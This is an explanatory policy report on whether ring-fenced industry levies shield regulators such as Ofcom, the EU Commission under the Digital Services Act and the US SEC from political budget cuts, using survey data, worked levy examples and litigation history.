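# Ring-Fenced Industry Funding for Regulators, and Whether It Protects Them from Political Cuts

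## What does it mean to ring-fence a regulator's industry funding?

Under ring-fenced industry funding, the firms that a regulator oversees pay a compulsory charge, and the law reserves the proceeds for the cost of overseeing them. Ofcom, the communications regulator in the United Kingdom, gets most of its money from the broadcasters, telecoms providers and postal firms it regulates (Ofcom, 2024). The usual alternative is an appropriation, which is a legislature's permission to spend a stated sum, normally for one year. A regulator funded by appropriations has to compete for money with schools, pensions and the army every year. Supporters of industry funding hope to remove the regulator from that competition and so protect it from politicians who want to shrink it.

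### Why a budget is a political lever

A regulator with wide statutory powers still needs paid staff to use them. If a government dislikes a set of safety rules, it needs a bill and a public vote to repeal them. If it instead cuts the regulator's staff by a third, the rules all remain law, but fewer people check whether firms obey them. The cut is also easier to explain away, because governments trim budgets for many reasons.

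The amount a fee raises can determine how much an agency regulates, including how often and how promptly it acts, according to *Federal User Fees* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. An independent regulator will sometimes take decisions that do not suit the government of the day. The government may then restrict the regulator's resources to limit what it can do, according to *Equipping agile and autonomous regulators*, a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point", a moment when undue influence is easier than usual. This is a claim about governments' incentives. The survey behind the report covered how 57 regulators in 31 countries obtain and manage money and staff, but it did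 not track what happened to enforcement after a cut.

Yearly appropriations can disrupt a regulator's work even when nobody is targeting it. Congress has enacted every regular appropriations bill on time for only three fiscal years since 1977, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), an official guide to US federal budgeting. When a bill is late, agencies usually run on a stopgap law that specifies a level of spending. Without one, they shut down, with limited exceptions. Even after Congress appropriates money, the President may ask Congress to take it back, and may withhold it for up to 45 days while Congress decides. Congress agreed to $9.4 billion of these rescissions in 2025.

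### Levies, taxes and fines

"Fee" is the broad term for any payment that a regulated firm makes towards its regulator. Some fees pay for a single act, such as processing a licence application, and the regulator can refuse to act until it is paid. A levy is a compulsory charge on the firms in an industry, whether or not they have asked for anything. Levies are the more common way to fund a regulator's general running costs, because much of its work (writing rules, watching the market, investigating complaints) has no single customer to bill.

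By one test, a levy is a tax, because the government uses its sovereign power to compel payment. The White House groups regulatory fees with income taxes, customs duties and court fines for this reason. A levy differs from a general tax in who pays and what the money is for. US policy confines "user charges", the federal term that includes regulatory fees, to people who get a special benefit from a programme or are subject to its regulation. A general tax falls on much of the population, and the legislature may spend it on anything.

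Ring-fencing legally reserves money for one purpose and forbids any other use. Charging an industry does not by itself ring-fence the money. In the United States, some user charges go into the Treasury's general fund along with income tax. Taxes can also be ring-fenced. Belgium's energy regulator, CREG, used to be funded by surcharges on electricity and gas. Since January 2022, the Belgian finance ministry has collected a special excise duty on both and paid CREG from it, up to the budget that parliament approves, according to the OECD's *Financial resources*, a chapter in the same report.

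Fines are easier to distinguish from levies, because a fine punishes a firm for breaking a rule, whereas a levy is due even from firms that obey every rule. Ofcom passes all its fines to the Treasury, including the largest it has imposed, £50 million on Royal Mail in 2018, and uses none of them to cover its running costs. This separation has a good reason, since a regulator that depended on fines would have a motive to find breaches and would run short of money in any year when firms behaved well.

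Spending authority is the legal power to spend money already collected. The GAO stresses that US law treats this as separate from the power to collect. Congress can grant one without the other, though it has often granted both. A reserve is money that a regulator keeps from one year to help it through a later one. Latvia's utilities regulator, for example, keeps surplus fee income in an account at the treasury. If the account exceeds 25% of the regulator's fee revenue, the regulator returns the excess to firms by lowering their payments.

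### Four decisions, and how a politician can use each

How far a ring-fence protects a regulator depends on who sets the total, who collects the money, who holds it and who permits the regulator to spend it. For example, a fictional Ferry Safety Office needs 100 million a year to inspect ships and gets the money from ferry companies, but a minister wants fewer inspections.

If the minister sets the total, cutting the Office's budget is simple. The minister announces a levy of 80 million, which pleases the ferry companies, and the Office has to drop 20 million of work. Real regulators vary a good deal in who sets the total. The US Congress in effect sets it for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, because the law directs the SEC to collect fees that match its annual appropriation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises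 national banks, decides how much it needs and bills the banks. Among the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 43% set their own fee levels, 45% proposed a level to parliament or government, and the remaining 12% had no direct involvement in setting the fee.

Suppose instead that the law fixes the levy at 100 million but a ministry sends out the bills. The minister can send them late or be lenient with companies that do not pay, and the Office may have only 60 million when salaries are due. Three in four fee-funded regulators avoid this by collecting the money themselves; for 17%, a ministry or other government body collects it. Sometimes another regulator does. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors, has the Financial Conduct Authority collect its levy on insurers and part of its levy on companies that prepare accounts, according to the FRC's *Funding*.

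A legislature can also make fee collection depend on how much public money it appropriates. The US Environmental Protection Agency may not charge its fee for registering pesticides in any year when Congress appropriates less than a set minimum for certain pesticide work, and the Food and Drug Administration has to refund its prescription drug fees under a similar rule. These clauses are presumably meant to stop fees from replacing public money, but as a side effect, a cut in public money can also cut off the fees. If the Ferry Safety Office received 10 million from public funds and 90 million from companies under a clause like this, a legislature that withheld the 10 million would also stop the 90 million.

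The next step is holding the money. Suppose the companies pay their 100 million in full into a treasury account, and the finance minister moves 25 million of it to road repairs. This is called diversion, and it is common. For 38% of fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, the law allowed fee revenue to go to other purposes, usually the central government budget. A large majority of that group reported that this had happened several times in the previous five years. Diversion was possible for 28% of the regulators whose fees followed cost recovery (a total set to equal the regulator's costs) and for 75% of the others. The OECD warns that this is only a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because a levy that just covers costs leaves no surplus for a finance ministry to take.

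Custody also affects whether a regulator can build reserves. Only 11% of the surveyed regulators could freely carry unspent money into the next year, and 49% could do so under conditions. The rest could not, so they had no reserves of their own to draw on if a later budget cut their funding.

Finally, the Office may hold all 100 million in its own account but still need permission to spend it. If the legislature permits 70 million, the other 30 million goes unspent, and the ferry companies have paid for inspections that never take place. Controls can also be narrower, such as a cap on one category of spending or a restriction on foreign travel. Some 53% of regulators could face controls of this sort after their budgets had been approved, and for about one in three the controls did not need the legislature's consent.

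The minister can cut an Office's funding by controlling any one of these four steps. An Office that sets, collects and holds its own levy is still exposed if someone else decides how much of it the Office may withdraw.

### From least to most insulated

The common arrangements differ in how many of the four decisions they leave with politicians. The table lists them from most to least exposed.

| Arrangement | Who fixes the yearly sum | Simplest way to bring 100 million down to 80 million |
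|---|---|---|
| General appropriation | The legislature | Vote 80 million |
| Fees go to the treasury and offset an appropriation | The legislature | Vote 80 million; either the firms pay less or the treasury keeps the difference |
| The regulator spends a levy under a government cap | The regulator, below a ceiling that the government sets | Lower the ceiling |
| The regulator keeps a levy and spends it without further permission | The regulator | Amend the statute, or appoint a head who charges the firms less |

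The SEC is an example of the offsetting arrangement. Congress can still cut its budget, but because the SEC's fees rise and fall with its appropriation, a cut doesn't reduce the deficit. The saving goes to the people who trade securities. This gives politicians who want to reduce spending less reason to cut the SEC's budget, but it doesn't deter those who want weaker enforcement.

Ofcom is subject to a cap that ministers set in their periodic review of public spending. It is debatable whether a capped levy is safer than an offset appropriation. A regulator under a cap does not have to win a vote every year, but ministers can lower the cap on their own, which may be easier than getting a divided legislature to change an appropriation.

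The most insulated group includes Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities, which sets its own budget each year on a cost-recovery basis, needs no approval from the Irish parliament, and carries unspent money forward without outside review. The Bank of England recovers about 97% of its operating costs through levies and fees, and its own governing body, the Court, approves its medium-term spending plans. The OCC is also in this group, although it is part of the US Treasury. Its head, the Comptroller, may charge banks whatever he or she thinks necessary, and can also shrink the office by charging less, without asking Congress.

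Even here, the protection depends on the statute. The US government has trust funds, which hold money that a law reserves for a stated purpose, and the White House notes that the government can change the purpose, or the amount it collects, by changing the law. A ring-fence therefore makes a cut slower and more visible, but a determined legislature can still make one.

### What regulators told the OECD

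The OECD sent out its survey in January 2021, and its *Methodology* sets out the sample's limits. The 57 regulators all belong to an OECD network and oversee energy, electronic communications, transport or water. Fifty-one are legally independent, which may be a higher share than among economic regulators generally. The regulators answered questions about themselves, and OECD staff checked the answers against public sources where they could.

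Half of the 57 regulators were funded by fees alone, 28% by the national budget alone and 22% by a mix. In the OECD's *Source of funding of regulators, by sector and country*, every regulator listed for Germany, France and Spain drew on the national budget, while every one listed for Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom drew on fees, so national wealth does not explain the pattern.

Of the 56 regulators that answered the question about budget approval, 91% submitted their costs to the legislature or the budget authority for approval before each budget cycle. Even if the five or so that did not were all funded only by fees, more than four in five fee-only regulators still had to seek approval. Budgets ran for a single year at 90% of regulators, although the OECD holds that multi-year funding can insulate a regulator from politically motivated changes. The executive could alter the approved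 budgets of more than a quarter of regulators without the legislature's agreement.

The OECD insists that how budgets are decided and how freely a regulator can manage its funds matter at least as much as where the money comes from. Its table lists the Latvian and Irish utilities regulators as fee-funded, but in Latvia legislation sets the fee and parliament approves the budget, while the Irish regulator sets its own fee and approves its own budget. A study that compared "fee-funded" with "budget-funded" regulators would group these two together and miss most of what matters to a politician considering a cut.

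The survey is more than five years old, but there is little sign of major change since. Between 2018 and 2023, the average OECD score for regulators' independence went from 4.11 to 4.14 on a scale of 0 to 6. That score covers independence in general, so it is only indirect evidence about funding.

Most regulators of every funding type said they had had enough money over the previous five years. Those funded by a mix of fees and public money were the most likely to report a shortfall, at 41%, and the OECD does not claim to know why. The sector may matter as much as the source of funding. 35% of transport regulators reported a shortfall, against 8% of energy regulators, but the survey went out during the pandemic, which had sharply reduced rail and air travel. Regulators funded from the national budget saw uncertainty and the transfer of their money to other bodies or emergencies as threats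 to their funding. Fee-funded regulators worried about the firms that paid them and about losing income in an industry downturn.

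## How is a levy calculated, and how stable is the income?

A fixed-share levy takes a constant percentage of what an industry earns, so the regulator's income follows the market:

income = rate × industry revenue

India's telecoms regulator, for example, asked for 0.05% of revenue. Cost recovery starts from the regulator's budget instead and divides it among the firms:

firm's bill = regulator's cost × (firm's charging base ÷ all firms' charging bases added together)

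The charging base is the measure of size that determines each firm's share. It is often revenue, but a law can also use the number of users or, for AI developers, computing power.

A hybrid formula calculates each firm's bill by cost recovery but caps it, for example at a small percentage of the firm's revenue or profit. The law then has to specify whether the regulator goes without the amount above the cap or the other firms pay it.

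### Three ferry companies in a slump and a boom

Suppose the Ferry Safety Office, which still needs 100 million a year, charges three companies: Northern, Coastal and Island. Their combined revenue in a normal year is 10 billion. In the slump, Northern loses two-fifths of its revenue and the other two lose none, so the industry's revenue falls by 20%. In the boom, the industry's revenue is double its normal level, and most of the growth goes to Northern. The table gives the figures for Northern, Coastal and Island in that order.

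| | Normal year | Revenue falls 20% | Revenue doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billions) | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 |
| Fixed share of 1% (millions) | 50 + 30 + 20 = 100 | 30 + 30 + 20 = 80 | 120 + 60 + 20 = 200 |
| Cost recovery (millions) | 50 + 30 + 20 = 100 | 37.5 + 37.5 + 25 = 100 | 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 |
| Cost recovery, ceiling of 1.1% of revenue (millions) | 50 + 30 + 20 = 100 | 33 + 33 + 22 = 88 | 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 |

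Under the fixed share, Northern pays 20 million less in the slump and the other companies' bills don't change. The Office's income falls by the same 20 million, although it has as many ships to inspect as before. Under cost recovery, the Office gets its 100 million, but the effective rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. Coastal and Island each pay a quarter more than last year on the same revenue because their competitor's revenue fell. In the boom, Island's bill halves even though its own business hasn't changed.

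The ceiling has no effect in the boom. In the slump, every company's bill would come to 1.25% of its revenue, so all three reach the ceiling and none can cover the missing 12 million. If the ceiling were based on profit instead and Northern made a loss in the slump, Northern would pay nothing. Coastal and Island would then have to split the full 100 million, if their profits were large enough, and Coastal's bill would double to 60 million.

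The boom also creates political risks for an Office funded by a fixed share of revenue. The Office receives 100 million more than it needs, so diverting the surplus is easy to justify, and the ferry companies can reasonably ask for a lower rate. If they get the rate cut to 0.5% and revenue later returns to 10 billion, the Office will receive 50 million.

A fixed share gives a regulator some protection from a hostile government because nobody has to approve a total each year. A minister who wants a smaller Office must change the rate, which takes a new law if the rate is in a statute. Cost recovery protects a regulator from the market, but it needs a new cost figure every year, and a minister who controls that figure can cut it in a boom as easily as in a slump. Its protection from politicians therefore depends on the process for setting the total.

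### The rail safety levy and Ofcom's charges

Britain's rail safety levy combines flat charges for small companies with a shared bill for large ones. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, charges nothing to companies with turnover below £1 million, £1,000 to those between £1 million and £5 million, and £5,000 to those between £5 million and £10 million. Above £10 million, it divides the levy according to each company's relevant turnover. To help companies budget, ORR's *How we are funded* puts past payments at around 0.1% of relevant turnover, or about £200,000 on turnover of £200 million. That figure dates from before April 2015, so the current rate may be different.

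The flat charges are consistent with that rate. £1,000 is 0.1% of £1 million and £5,000 is 0.1% of £5 million, so small companies pay at most about the same rate as large ones have paid, and usually less. Since the small companies' charges are fixed, the large ones presumably pay for any rise in the ORR's safety costs.

The levy pays only for the ORR's health and safety work. Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track, pays for almost all of the ORR's economic regulation through a licence fee. Because only one company pays this fee, the ORR doesn't have to apportion it, but it has nobody else to charge if the fee is cut. The ORR's work on roads depends on funding from the Department for Transport.

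Ofcom recovers its costs sector by sector, so postal firms do not pay for the regulation of television. The size of a sector's bill depends on how much work Ofcom does there, and each company's share depends on its revenue. A small sector that needs a lot of supervision can therefore face a higher rate than a large one that needs little. The charges are subject to the spending cap that ministers set.

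Ofcom's income from radio spectrum depends more directly on the government. Companies pay Ofcom for licences to use particular frequencies, and Ofcom passes most of the money to the Treasury. With the Treasury's agreement, it keeps the rest to pay for managing the spectrum and for its competition work.

The Online Safety Act 2023 brought large online services into Ofcom's fee system. The Act bases these fees on "qualifying worldwide revenue", and providers below a revenue threshold do not pay. Using worldwide revenue matters for a national regulator because many of the largest services earn most of their money outside the United Kingdom.

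### The EU's fee on large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest of them directly. It can designate a service as "very large" once 45 million people, about 10% of the EU's population, use it each month. Designated services have extra duties, including paying an annual supervisory fee. There were 24 designated services in December 2025, and the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

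The fee recovers the cost of supervision, up to a ceiling. The detailed rules are in a regulation that the Commission adopted in March 2023, published in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. By the end of June, the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year. It then gives each service a coefficient based on its average monthly users in the EU. A service with 45 to 54.9 million users has a coefficient of 1, and each further 10 million users adds 0.2, so a service with 100 million users has a coefficient of 2. The Commission adjusts the coefficient for the part of the year in which the service was designated, then divides the estimated cost among the services in proportion to the results. It sends provisional bills by the end of September and final ones by the end of November, and payment is due by 31 December, before the year it covers.

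No provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the preceding financial year. If a provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the cap is based on the group's profit. A group that made €10 billion could pay at most €5 million, and a group that made a loss would pay nothing. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) justifies the cap as a way to respect providers' ability to pay, including that of loss-making providers. Reuters' *Big online firms face 0.1% supervisory fee under new EU rules* (2022) reported that a draft of the DSA had a higher ceiling of 0.1% of annual net income.

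The ceiling does not normally reduce the Commission's income, because the Commission charges the shortfall to providers that are still below their own ceilings. If that pushes another provider to its ceiling, the Commission repeats the process until it has allocated the full amount. This works only if the industry is profitable enough. To raise the roughly €55 million that the Commission charged in 2025, the designated groups need combined profits of at least €110 billion. Google, Meta and Amazon together earn well over that, so the income is safe for now, but it depends heavily on a few very profitable American companies.

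A newcomer such as ChatGPT may pay little or nothing in its first year. A designation starts to count four months after the Commission notifies the provider, so a service designated in August 2026 can owe at most about a month's fee for that year. If OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, made no profit in 2025, its fee ceiling for 2026 would be zero and the other platforms would pay its share.

The levy income has been reliable so far. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to pay for supervision in 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported. It charged €54,819,372 in 2025 for 2026, and every provider paid by the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

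Spending has been less predictable than income. The Commission spent €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had estimated for 2025, partly because it recruited 80 new staff later than planned. It must deduct the surplus of €15.7 million, or 27% of the estimate, from its cost estimate for 2027, which lowers the fees it charges in 2026.

Article 43 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, ring-fences the fees by making them "external assigned revenue", the EU's term for outside money that its budget reserves for a particular purpose. The fees cover only the supervision tasks that the DSA lists. The Commission's other work under the DSA, such as monitoring national laws and writing general guidance, cost €3.6 million in 2025, which came from the ordinary EU budget.

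### What the General Court annulled

Meta and TikTok sued over their first bills, which the Commission issued in November 2023. The successful part of their cases concerned how the Commission had counted users. Under cost recovery, each firm's bill depends on both its own numbers and its rivals', so a platform that undercounts its users shifts costs to the others. The Commission doubted that the platforms' own figures were comparable, because the platforms had used different methods and some had claimed confidentiality. It instead estimated every service's users by a single method, using data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached a description of the method to each bill.

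TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures that platforms report themselves, and that it had no legal basis for introducing a counting method in this way. On 10 September 2025 the General Court (2025), the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected the first argument and accepted the second. It saw good reasons for a common method, since each service's share of the fee depends on its size relative to the others, not on its exact number of users.

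The Commission put its method for calculating user numbers in the wrong legal instrument. The DSA requires the detailed methodology for the fee to be in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission adopts after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can object before the act takes effect. The 2023 regulation is a delegated act, but on user numbers it only listed three possible sources, including "any other information available to the Commission". The actual method appeared only in the annex to the individual bills, which are implementing decisions and do not go through the same scrutiny.

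The Commission replied that a detailed method in a delegated act might need updating every year, and that leaving it out helped protect business secrets. The court rejected both arguments because the method was already general and applied to every provider, and the confidential data did not appear in the annex.

The court annulled the 2023 bills for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but it found no error in the duty to pay and left the 2023 regulation in place, according to *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on both judgments. It also kept the annulled bills in force until the Commission replaces them, for up to 12 months after the judgments become final. The judges worried that immediately refunding TikTok and others with similar cases could leave the Commission without the money to supervise platforms. This is a useful precedent for levy-funded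 regulators, at least in the EU, because the court found the bills unlawful without causing a sudden budget shortfall.

The Commission has appealed both judgments. It filed the Meta appeal on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. Both appeals were still pending at the end of March 2026. The judgments are not final, and the 12 months do not start, until the appeals end. The Commission could also fix the problem by putting its method in a new or amended delegated act. But Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, that this work had become a lower priority for the Commission.

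The companies have kept suing, and the European Commission counted eleven pending cases at the end of March 2026, including six against the fees it charged in 2025. The newer cases challenge the use of group-wide profits as well as the user figures, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

The group-profit argument could damage the levy more than the counting-method argument that has already succeeded. Article 43 limits the fee to 0.05% of the provider's "worldwide annual net income", while the 2023 regulation uses the income of the whole group. TikTok's provider, for example, is a Dublin company that belongs to the Chinese group ByteDance. If only the local company's profit counted, the ceiling could fall sharply for any platform whose European subsidiary reports little profit. The Commission would then have to recover more from the remaining providers,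 and TikTok has challenged that redistribution too. The General Court did not rule on either point in 2025, because the counting method was enough to decide the case. The Commission can fix a procedural fault with a new delegated act, but if the DSA itself requires a lower ceiling, only new legislation can raise it.

### Bases, thresholds, time lags and reserves

A levy based on domestic business tends to match the regulator's work, but where an online company earned its money is sometimes unclear, and a multinational may be able to book sales through a subsidiary abroad. A levy based on worldwide business is harder to avoid, but it makes a firm's bill depend on activity the regulator does not oversee. The EU uses both, dividing the cost among firms by their European users and capping each firm's fee according to its worldwide profit. Profit is a riskier measure than revenue because a large,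 fast-growing firm can go for years without making any.

Most levies exempt small firms, which spares the regulator from collecting trivial sums. The revenue lost to an exemption depends on the formula. If the Ferry Safety Office stopped charging Island in a normal year, a fixed share would bring in 80 million instead of 100 million. Under cost recovery, the Office would still collect 100 million, with Northern paying 62.5 million and Coastal 37.5 million. A high threshold also leaves the regulator dependent on a few large payers, who can afford to challenge their bills in court, as the EU's experience suggests.

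The age of the data determines when a slump reduces the regulator's income. If the ferry levy used the previous year's revenue, a fixed share would still raise 100 million during the slump and 80 million the year after. The Office would have time to plan, but Northern would owe 50 million in the year its revenue collapsed. The EU's lag is longer. Poor profits in 2026 would lower the ceilings for the fees that the Commission charges in 2027 to pay for supervision in 2028.

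A regulator funded by a fixed share needs reserves more than one funded by cost recovery, because it has to save in good years to get through bad ones. Few regulators are free to do this. The EU's fee works without such a reserve because the Commission returns any surplus through lower fees and recovers any deficit through higher ones. This correction is slow, so if the Commission had overspent in 2025, it would have had to find the cash elsewhere until it recovered the money through the fees due at the end of 2026.

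A credit against future fees is simpler than a refund, but it does not always go to the firms that overpaid. The surplus from 2025 came from the platforms that paid fees in 2024. Reddit and Roblox were not among them but would receive a small part of the benefit if they owe a fee for the last weeks of 2026.

Another problem is that new regulators have to hire people before they can send out bills. The European Commission's costs under the DSA began in November 2022, but the first fees from the platforms it supervises did not arrive until the end of 2023. The Commission explains that the general EU budget had to cover some of the costs in between. The rules allowed it to add the rest to its first fee estimate.

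## What happened when the US Congress refused to let market regulators keep their fees?

The SEC charges fees on stock trades, but it can spend only what Congress permits each year. In June 2010, congressional negotiators agreed to let the SEC fund itself from those fees, then reversed the decision less than two weeks later. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or oil. It has no comparable fees because Congress has repeatedly declined to create them. The main federal bank regulators don't need Congress to approve their spending each year. All these agencies do related work under the same Congress, so comparing them gives some idea of how the refusals affected the SEC and the CFTC.

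### Schapiro's case for self-funding

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress drafted the financial regulation bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, wanted the bill to let the agency keep and spend its own fees. In an April 2010 speech, *Statement Concerning Agency Self-Funding*, she argued that self-funding would make the SEC more independent, let it plan several years ahead and help it keep up with the firms it oversees.

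Her evidence was mostly about staff. The SEC had 3,800 employees to oversee about 35,000 entities, including 11,500 investment advisers, 7,800 mutual funds and more than 10,000 public companies. Trading volume had more than doubled since 2003. Yet between 2004 and 2007, the enforcement and examination programmes lost 10% of their professional staff, and the SEC halved its funding for new technology projects.

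Later figures support her account. The SEC's average staff fell 9%, from 3,759 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2005 to 3,431 in fiscal 2007, according to GAO's *SEC Workforce Changes* (2026). A full-time equivalent is one person's full-time hours for a year, and the US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year. By fiscal 2010, staffing had recovered only to 3,664.

Congress had raised the SEC's budget after the Enron accounting scandal, but then its priorities shifted while markets kept growing. Schapiro did not describe this as an attack on the SEC. Neglect of this kind may be a bigger risk to a regulator than a deliberate cut, because no politician has to defend it.

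She also pointed out that the SEC was bringing in more than it cost. In 2010 it collected about $1.5 billion in fees, a third more than the roughly $1.12 billion Congress let it spend, and the Treasury kept the difference. This made the case for self-funding sound fairer, but it also gave Congress a financial reason to refuse, because the Treasury would have lost roughly $380 million a year if the SEC had kept all its fees.

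### The compromise of June 2010

The trade publication Compliance Week reported that House and Senate lawmakers agreed on 16 June 2010 that the SEC should fund itself from its fees. Later that month, they replaced that agreement with a compromise from Senator Richard Shelby. The SEC would still need an appropriation every year. In return, it could send its budget request to Congress without White House approval and would get a reserve fund of up to $100 million for items such as technology.

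Shelby said the SEC's "severe managerial and operational failures", such as its failure to stop Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud, made him unwilling to give up control of its funding, Compliance Week reported. The Madoff case shows that the SEC needed outside scrutiny, but it can also support Schapiro's position, because she wanted money partly for systems to sort and retrieve tips that might expose the next fraud.

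Congress used the yearly budget for this kind of scrutiny. The 2012 budget law came with instructions for the SEC to report within 30 days on its leasing practices and its unauthorised destruction of documents (Hamilton, 2011, *President Signs Legislation Funding SEC for FY 2012*). A congressional committee can also demand answers at a hearing, but an agency has more reason to cooperate when the people asking control its next budget.

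The reserve fund gave the SEC a little real independence. The SEC could deposit up to $50 million a year and spend it on whatever it thought necessary without an annual appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Title III* (2025), a briefing for Congress. But a full fund held only about a month's spending at the SEC's 2010 budget, so it could pay for a new computer system or cover a short funding gap but couldn't replace a lost appropriation.

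### House proposals and final budgets

In Dodd-Frank, Congress also promised to double the SEC's budget by 2015, but it still had to approve each increase. Republicans won the House in November 2010, and many of them thought the SEC should become more efficient before it got more money. Compliance Week wrote that without self-funding, the SEC had little beyond old promises and whatever the current Congress chose to give it.

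The first full budget fight was over fiscal 2011. President Obama asked for $1.258 billion for the SEC, an increase of about $138 million. House Republicans proposed cutting the agency's budget by $48 million, and the final deal raised it by $74 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC gets modest bump in its fiscal 2011 budget* (2011). Stephen Crimmins, a former SEC enforcement lawyer, complained that Congress was ignoring that the SEC did not use tax dollars. He was right, but his argument would only persuade people who objected to the SEC's cost.

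The next year went much the same way. A House budget plan called for $906 million, far below what the SEC already had. A later House spending proposal would have frozen the budget at $1.185 billion, $222 million below the SEC's request. The final law gave the SEC $1.321 billion, as Hamilton recorded, so it got about three-fifths of the increase it had asked for. The same law took $25 million out of the reserve fund, a quarter of its maximum balance.

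In 2015, the House Appropriations Committee approved another freeze for fiscal 2016, at $222 million below the request, and tried to bar the SEC from using its reserve. Compliance Week called the bill "eerily similar" to the one from four years earlier. The SEC's average staff still grew from 4,078 in fiscal 2015 to 4,404 in fiscal 2016, according to GAO. From 2011 to 2017, while Republicans held the House, it grew by 23%.

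These House bills are weak evidence that the yearly vote left the SEC short of money, because the Senate and the White House pushed the final figures up. The uncertainty is better evidence of harm. For the first half of fiscal 2011, the SEC ran on a series of short-term funding laws while proposals for its budget ranged from a cut to a 12% increase, so it couldn't sensibly hire people it might be unable to pay.

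In July 2025, a large tax and spending law, which President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill, abolished the reserve fund and moved its remaining money to the Treasury. The fund had $56 million available at the end of September 2024. Congress's budget office estimated that abolishing it would save $448 million over ten years, close to the full $50 million a year that the SEC could have deposited. The fund had been the main financial concession in the 2010 compromise. Critics called it a slush fund, while supporters saw it as compensation for losing self-funding.

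### A flat budget and a shrinking staff

In its *FY 2025 Congressional Budget Justification*, the last budget request under President Biden, the SEC asked for $2.594 billion and 5,073 full-time equivalents. Congress kept its operating budget at $2.149 billion, the same as the year before and 17% below the request. The SEC had already stopped hiring at the start of fiscal 2024 because of its funding levels. This is the clearest recent case of the problem Schapiro described, since Congress refused to fund growth that the agency wanted and the fees could have covered.

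The SEC's leadership changed in January 2025, and pressure on its staff began to come from the executive branch. President Trump froze federal hiring and ordered agencies to prepare for large staff cuts. The SEC offered its employees early retirement and payments to leave, and the government's personnel office offered them deferred resignation. In fiscal 2025, 871 people left, about 18% of the workforce. By January 2026 the SEC had about 4,000 employees, only about 9% more than its average in 2010.

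Congress had not cut the SEC's budget in this period. Paul Atkins became chairman in April 2025. In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Appropriations Subcommittee*, Atkins (2025) supported the President's request for another $2.149 billion for fiscal 2026, which he said would be about $100 million more than the smaller agency needed to maintain its operations. Under Shelby's compromise, the SEC could have asked Congress for more without White House approval, but that right is of little use when the chairman agrees with the President.

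The SEC requested $1.908 billion for fiscal 2027, 11% less than its fiscal 2026 budget, although it wanted slightly more staff than it had after the departures, according to CIO's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC* (2026). Jessica Magee, a lawyer who defends firms in SEC cases, expected the tighter budget to make newly registered investment advisers wait longer for a review, as reported in Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026).

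Appropriators in the Republican House then proposed about $118 million more than the SEC had asked for, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Financial Services and General Government*, in which the Democrats still criticize the bill for underfunding the agency. So legislative control can soften a cut proposed by the executive. If the SEC had been free to set its own budget in 2026, Atkins could have adopted the lower figure without anyone's approval. But the House sometimes proposes less than the executive does. A year earlier, one of its committees proposed about $2.03 billion, less than the President's request of $2.149 billion, and the final law provided the full request.

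The annual spending bill also lets Congress control individual projects. The House's fiscal 2027 bill would bar the SEC from implementing the Consolidated Audit Trail, a trade-tracking system that helps the agency detect fraud and insider trading. Many riders like this never reach the final law, but the SEC faces the threat every year.

Because the SEC's fees now have to match its appropriation, they no longer produce the surplus that Schapiro complained about. In May 2025, after collecting its whole appropriation for the year, the SEC cut the rate from $27.80 per million dollars of trades to zero. At the old rate, the seller of $10,000 of shares paid about 28 cents. Lower fees are good for investors, but they also prevent the SEC from saving money in a busy year on the stock market for use in a bad one.

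### Did fewer staff mean fewer cases?

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). The decline began before the agency lost staff, so the staff losses cannot fully explain it. The table combines enforcement counts from National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) with staff figures from GAO and, for 2025, an estimate from Atkins's testimony. The 2026 staff figure is a January headcount, so it is not exactly comparable with the others.

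| Fiscal year | SEC staff | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,606 | 784 |
| 2024 | 4,920 | 583 |
| 2025 | about 4,550 | 456 |
| 2026 | about 4,000 | 348 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the SEC's staff grew by 7%, but its enforcement actions fell by 26%. If actions had changed in proportion to staff numbers since 2023, the SEC would have filed about 680 in 2026. On that crude calculation, the smaller workforce accounts for roughly a quarter of the decline between 2023 and 2026.

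The true share could be larger. Cases often take years to build, so the number filed in 2026 partly depends on who was investigating in 2024 and 2025. The people who left may also have been unusually valuable. The enforcement division lost 18% of its staff in fiscal 2025, and 33 of the 61 employees GAO interviewed said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or specialist expertise. But GAO did not choose those 61 to represent the workforce, and it interviewed them in May and June 2025, when the departures were very recent.

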